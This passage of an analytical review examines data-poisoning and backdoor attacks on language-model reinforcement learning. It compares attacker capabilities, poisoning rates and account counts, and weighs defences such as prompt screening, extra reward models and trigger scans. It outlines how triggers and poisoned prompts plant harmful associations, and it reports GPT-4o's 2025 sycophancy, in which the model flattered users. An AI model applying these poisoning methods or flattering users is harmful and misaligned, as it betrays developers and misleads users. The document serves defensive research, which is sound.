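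Each of their poisoned items combines a problem that a program can check with a harmful request. The surrounding instructions lead the model to stop if it refuses the request, which leaves the problem unsolved and earns no reward. If the model complies, it goes on to solve the problem and earns the reward. The checker correctly verifies the solution but has no way to penalize the harmful text before it.

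Guo and colleagues added 200 such items to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems and tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models gave harmful answers to 9–25% of harmful requests that included the trigger before training on the poisoned sets, and to 60–76% afterward. The abstract gives the average loss of safety as 73%, but the detailed results show a rise in harmful answers of about 55 percentage points, from 14% to 69%. Changing the size of the training set while keeping the number of poisoned items fixed made little difference to the effect, which agrees with *LLM Hypnosis*.

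Guo and colleagues' attack is in one respect the most similar to Chen and colleagues', because the attacker corrupts neither the ratings nor whatever assigns the reward. But Guo and colleagues' attacker contributes problems with reference answers to the training set, for example by publishing a dataset that a developer downloads, rather than acting as an ordinary user. Their trigger is also a long set of instructions that the attacker must supply again when using the finished model, so nobody would set it off by asking about a politician or a phone.

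Guo and colleagues also compared ways of planting a backdoor. About 50 examples in supervised training had the same effect as 200 items under automatic rewards. RLHF was the hardest to poison, even though the attacker corrupted both the reward model and the training data. This supports Rando and Tramèr's conclusion that planting a backdoor through RLHF is difficult.

Both this attack and *LLM Hypnosis* depend on prompts that produce the harmful answer only some of the time. Guo and colleagues ran candidate prompts on surrogate models and kept those with the most mixed results. Without that selection, success rates on three tests fell by 16 to 19 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' GEN method is meant to produce the same answer every time, so the model would learn nothing from a perfectly reliable GEN prompt under the training algorithm that Guo and colleagues used.

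### Why 1% and 5% do not conflict

The table shows how much control each attacker has over training and which poisoning rates produced the main results. "Steers" means the attacker influences the answer only through the prompt.

| Attack | Prompt | Answer | Rating | Reward model | Poisoning rate | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Writes | Steers | No control | Unaltered | 1% of prompts | Average toxicity |
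| Rando and Tramèr | Writes | Picks one of two | Falsifies | Corrupted | 5% of comparisons | Harmfulness of answers |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reuses | Writes | Falsifies | Corrupted | 1–5% of comparisons | Share of answers with the wanted opinion |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Adds trigger | Picks one of two | Falsifies | None | 0.5% of comparisons if selected, 4–5% if random | Harmfulness of answers |
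| Sanderson and colleagues | Adds trigger | Writes some | Falsifies | Corrupted | 5% of comparisons and 2% of refusal examples | Share of harmful answers |
| *LLM Hypnosis* | Writes | Steers | Falsifies | None | 10% of examples | Share of tests with the false answer |
| Guo and colleagues | Writes | Steers | No control | Unaltered checker | About 2% of problems | Share of harmful answers |

Chen and colleagues set a lower standard for success than Rando and Tramèr, who wanted a trigger that would make a chatbot comply with any kind of harmful request, including kinds missing from the poisoned data. Chen and colleagues only wanted to raise the average toxicity score of replies to comments that were already abusive. Even in their best Llama-2 result, most of the replies could have been harmless, and a jailbreak that failed that often would have seemed a poor result to Rando and Tramèr.

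Rando and Tramèr's attacker had to introduce an error into a reward model trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons, then wait for PPO to exploit it. Chen and colleagues' attacker looks for errors that the reward model, a small toxicity classifier, already makes. GEN also avoids the difficulty that made Rando and Tramèr's attack so demanding, because it has the model copy its answer from the prompt.

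Model size doesn't explain the gap, because both teams used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. But Chen and colleagues started from Meta's finished chatbot, while Rando and Tramèr started from the raw model and did the supervised training themselves. If Chen and colleagues used their 20 to 40 updates per batch here too, that may have helped them, as a second PPO epoch helped Rando and Tramèr.

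The percentages also refer to very different amounts of data. Chen and colleagues' 1% was 40 prompts, and Rando and Tramèr's 5% was about 2,100 comparisons. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, comparing percentages understates the gap between the two results that the differences in goal and reward model need to explain. Chance may also account for part of the 1% result.

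Chen and colleagues' method might still work on a reward model trained on human preferences, since even Rando and Tramèr's clean reward models disagreed with the annotators on about one pair in four. But some of those disagreements must come from annotators being inconsistent, and a reward model can rank a pair wrongly without giving a toxic answer a high score. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same training system and judge them by the same measure, which none of these papers does. Without one, the 1% figure is no reason to think that prompts are more dangerous than false ratings.

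### Was it the first attack of its kind?

Chen and colleagues say they are the first to consider an attacker who poisons the data from the user's side. But Rando and Tramèr had already warned in 2023 that poisoning might become a worse problem if developers automatically used feedback from chat interfaces open to millions of untrusted people. Rando and Tramèr's attack also relied partly on prompts, since they assumed the developer would reuse the annotator's prompts during PPO.

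Chen and colleagues removed the need for a false rating. The earlier attackers in the table all altered answers or preferences, so it is reasonable to make the narrower claim that theirs appears to be the first attack on RLHF that uses prompts alone. But they exaggerate the contrast when they say that earlier attacks on the reward model require "complete control" over its training. Rando and Tramèr's attacker supplied a small fraction of the comparisons and had no control over how the developer used them.

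Three of the later papers study closely related attacks but do not cite Chen and colleagues. Sanderson and colleagues examine the same sequence of training stages but consider only attackers who change answers or preferences. Guo and colleagues present poisoning through prompts alone as a feature of their own method. *LLM Hypnosis* says that earlier attacks on preference data typically assumed control over both the user's query and the model's response, which does not fit Chen and colleagues' attacker, who only types prompts.

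## Could it happen to a deployed chatbot, and what would prevent it?

The attack only works if a company trains on what its users type, and the big chatbot companies still do. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company trains on ChatGPT conversations unless they are temporary chats or the user opts out. By default, it doesn't train on data from business customers or its API. An attacker could therefore still submit poisoned prompts through ChatGPT, but would have to opt in to training to use the API, which supplied InstructGPT's prompts.

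Anthropic used to train on conversations with its chatbot, Claude, only if users opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that terms in force from 25 September 2025 allow it unless users opt out. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* adds that the company may also train its Safeguards team's models on conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic could therefore use an attacker's obviously insulting prompts to train models that detect such attackers.

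Neither policy specifies which prompts enter reinforcement learning, how many, or how they are filtered first. A company could train a model to imitate a user's conversation, treat the conversation as evidence of what users like, or take prompts from it for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues' attack works only if the company uses the prompts for reinforcement learning, as InstructGPT's developers did, but no public document confirms this for a current chatbot.

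### When ChatGPT learned from its users' ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had added as an extra reward signal, as one probable cause. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, as saying that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

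Ordinary users' feedback had probably made a deployed OpenAI chatbot worse without anyone attacking it. The trouble came from ratings, not prompts, and it affected conversations in general, so the episode is more useful as evidence about detection than about this attack. OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It recognised the problem within days. A fault confined to answers about one politician would reach fewer people, and the company could easily mistake their complaints for political disagreement.

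### How many accounts would it take?

Chen and colleagues estimate that 2 to 10 attackers could supply 1% of a training set of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts, because the average InstructGPT user contributed 37.56 prompts. That average appears to be a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues report an average of 6.01 prompts per customer in the PPO training set and 31.55 in the separate validation set, used to check the model. These add up to exactly 37.56, but each customer's prompts went into only one of the sets, so the sum is not an average per customer. Dividing the size of each set by its average gives about 5,200 customers in training and 500 in validation, with an overall average of 8.3 prompts. The relevant figure for contributions to training is 6.01.

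The range of dataset sizes doesn't match InstructGPT either, since its PPO training set held 31,144 prompts. The table gives the number of accounts, rounded up, needed to supply 1% of each set.

| Training prompts | Poisoned prompts (1%) | Accounts at 37.56 each | Accounts at 6.01 each | Accounts at 200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 6 | 34 | 1 |
| 31,144 | 312 | 9 | 52 | 2 |

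The last column uses the limit set by Ouyang and colleagues, who kept at most 200 prompts per user. An attacker has no reason to submit as few prompts as the average customer, so this cap determines how many accounts an attack needs. Two accounts could have supplied 1% of InstructGPT's prompts. Correcting the average makes the attack look harder, but under the cap, Chen and colleagues' conclusion about a handful of accounts was, if anything, too cautious for the InstructGPT of 2022. A cap of 10 prompts per user would have raised the number of accounts from 2 to 32. The InstructGPT paper's appendix describes the cap as roughly 200 per organization, which would also stop an attacker from getting around it by opening more accounts within one organization.

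These counts assume the company keeps every prompt the attacker sends. A company with far more prompts than it needs will train on a sample, so the attacker's share of the whole pool matters. At the time of the sycophancy episode, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose each contributed one prompt and the company drew 20,000 at random. To make up 1% of the sample, the attacker would need about 5 million prompts in the pool, or 25,000 accounts sending 200 each. Real selection is unlikely to be random, and a preference for certain topics or difficult prompts could help or hurt the attacker. Still, we can't infer much about ChatGPT from an estimate based on InstructGPT's few thousand customers.

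### Does more honest data dilute the poison?

The percentages may be misleading in the other direction. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

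Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate written answers. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. If this also held for reinforcement learning, 40 bad prompts might work as well among 400,000 as among 4,000.

There are good reasons to doubt that the number of poisoned examples would matter most in Chen and colleagues' attack, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Souly and colleagues studied pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where the attacker writes the text that the model learns to produce. Chen and colleagues' attack works only if the model produces a toxic answer and the reward model overrates it. Also, Souly and colleagues' clean fine-tuning data consisted of ordinary instructions and of harmful requests without the trigger, so adding more did not teach the model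 that the trigger was harmless. A larger set of real users' prompts would contain more honest questions about iPhones, which weaken the association between that trigger and toxic answers. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in *LLM Hypnosis*, but its experiments with users' votes used invented or obscure facts that honest users would rarely mention.

Even if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned prompts rather than their proportion, those prompts must first be sampled for training. In the ChatGPT illustration, getting 40 poisoned prompts into the sample of 20,000 would still take about a million poisoned prompts from 5,000 accounts.

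### Would a stronger model take the bait?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack could be harder to mount against better models. They write that ChatGPT might reject many of the prompts, and that targeting the latest commercial models could require a much larger search for prompts that work. This makes the attack difficult to carry out at scale, a limitation that their abstract doesn't mention.

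Refusals could even work against the attacker. If the model answers a poisoned prompt politely and the reward model scores that answer well, training makes polite answers about the trigger more likely, which adds a small amount of safety training. But refusal training doesn't guarantee protection, since Llama-2-chat had it and still became more toxic in the experiments.

The other limitation that "The Dark Side of Human Feedback" gives is the reward model's accuracy. OpenAI says it rewards GPT-4o using signals from several sources, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. An attacker would have to find answers that score well on the combination without knowing how OpenAI weights each signal. That is a much harder target than a single hate-speech classifier, though nobody outside the company can say how much harder.

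### Screening prompts and accounts

A developer can check prompts for poison before training starts. GEN prompts are easier to catch because the toxic sentence and the added string are both visible in the prompt. Two of the four GEN prompts that Chen and colleagues print are insults ending in a run of exclamation marks. Chen and colleagues didn't test filters, but one for improbable text could flag the odd strings, and one for toxicity could flag the insults, provided it doesn't share the reward model's errors. Neither filter would catch many SEL prompts, which can pass for ordinary prose.

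Prompts from honest users can look strange too. Ouyang and colleagues' examples, which are invented but based on real usage, include the fragment "start with where" and a line about a video game repeated four times. A strict filter would discard such prompts along with the poisoned ones, leaving less training data that reflects how people type.

A company could also rewrite prompts before using them. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar for privacy reasons, when a contractor read customers' applications and wrote vaguer tasks based on them. Both SEL and GEN depend on exact wording, so paraphrasing would probably break many of their prompts, but it would also remove some of the realism that makes users' prompts valuable. Using only prompts written by the company's own contractors would stop this attack completely, but the model would then be trained on what contractors imagine users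 want.

Ordinary privacy filters might help by accident. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts containing personally identifiable information from their training data, and Anthropic and OpenAI both describe measures to reduce personal data. A filter that removes people's names could remove a politician's name, but it would not remove "China" or "iPhone".

A developer could catch an attacker who relies on volume by capping the number of prompts per account on any one topic, as well as the total. To build an association, the attacker must submit many prompts that share one word, and a single account sending 40 strange remarks about the same politician should stand out. Privacy measures make such a cap harder to apply. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID before using them, so it would have to apply the cap before that step or keep an anonymous label that links prompts from the same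 account.

Automatic anomaly detection has a poor record on related attacks. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, the conference version of their study, tried three kinds of detector developed mainly for image classification:

- One looked for poisoned examples that stood apart in the model's internal representations. They didn't stand apart, even when 5% of the data was poisoned and the backdoor worked.
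- Another grouped examples by how they would change the model. The groups made up mainly of poison contained only one to five examples each, too few to be worth removing.
- A third removed the 10% of examples that the model fitted worst, and missed most of the poison. Removing those it fitted best caught about 60% of the poison that the attacker had selected most carefully, but did badly against the other kinds.

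Those detectors could look for false labels, but Chen and colleagues' attacker submits none. The evidence of the attack is a toxic answer with a high score, which doesn't exist until training begins.

### Checking the answers during training

The only defence Chen and colleagues propose works at that point. Before training on a highly rewarded answer, the developer would check it with several other reward models and discard it if any of them rated it harmful. They did not test this, but it would probably help, because their attacker looks for answers on which two classifiers disagree, and a developer who ran both kinds would often see the same disagreement.

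Extra models help less if they make the same mistakes. If three models each miss 10% of toxic answers and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of toxic answers get past all three. If they were trained on similar data and miss the same answers, 10% still get through. In small tests, GEN still had some effect under other reward models, which suggests that errors do overlap.

More checks also reject more good answers. Three independent models that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless answers would together reject about 14%. Those errors would probably affect some groups more than others. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier research in which efforts to reduce toxicity made models worse at handling text from under-represented groups, because of biased associations in the training data.

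Giving a flagged answer a low reward is more useful than discarding it, because it would teach the model to avoid toxic answers about the trigger, whereas the model learns nothing from a discarded answer. Simply averaging the safety score with other scores could dilute it, as OpenAI believes happened to a protective signal in the GPT-4o episode when other signals were added. A safety check that can veto an answer avoids this problem.

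A developer could also run SEL on the real models in advance and use the mistakes it finds to retrain the reward model. The attacker cannot run it on those models, so the developer starts with better information. Chen and colleagues expect an arms race in which each side keeps finding new errors.

Certified robustness would be stronger protection than detection because it would put a mathematical limit on the damage any attacker could do. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, assume that a fixed share of incoming data comes from an attacker who can watch the model learn and choose the worst possible example each time. They calculate an upper bound on the resulting error, then choose training settings that keep the bound low without losing too much accuracy. In their image experiments, with 1–5% of the data poisoned, the error from every attack they tried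 stayed below the bound.

So far the method covers only simple cases, such as estimating an average or drawing a linear boundary between two classes. Bose and colleagues also applied it to a linear reward model built on features from an existing language model, but they leave deep learning to future work. Even a perfect certificate for a reward model would not stop Chen and colleagues' attack, which exploits errors that the reward model makes without any poisoning. The guarantee would have to cover the language model's training as well.

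### Testing the finished model

Backdoors are usually hard to find by testing because the tester doesn't know the trigger, but the search is much easier when the trigger has to be a common word. A developer could list well-known politicians, countries, companies and products, put each name into the same set of prompts, and compare the toxicity of the answers.

Checking 1,000 names with Chen and colleagues' 700 test prompts per name would take 700,000 short answers, a modest amount of compute. If scores vary as much as they did in Hugging Face's tutorial, GEN's typical gap of 0.09 would be about five times the standard error of the comparison, large enough to stand out even among 1,000 names. The prompts should include civil questions as well as abusive comments.

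A gap would not prove that anyone had attacked the model, since one of Chen and colleagues' clean models also had a wide gap. Developers would want to fix it whatever its cause. To find the cause, they could compare the model with its previous version, or with one trained without the suspect accounts' prompts. The test would also miss any harm it doesn't measure. OpenAI's experience with sycophancy shows how a model can pass every evaluation and still have an obvious fault that none of them covers.

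A developer who finds a planted association might weaken it with more training on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor that switched the model from English to German faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They did not test whether backdoors survive all the training that follows pretraining. Sanderson and colleagues reactivated a backdoor that had seemed to disappear, so going back to a copy of the model saved before the suspect prompts arrived would be safer than continuing to train the affected one.
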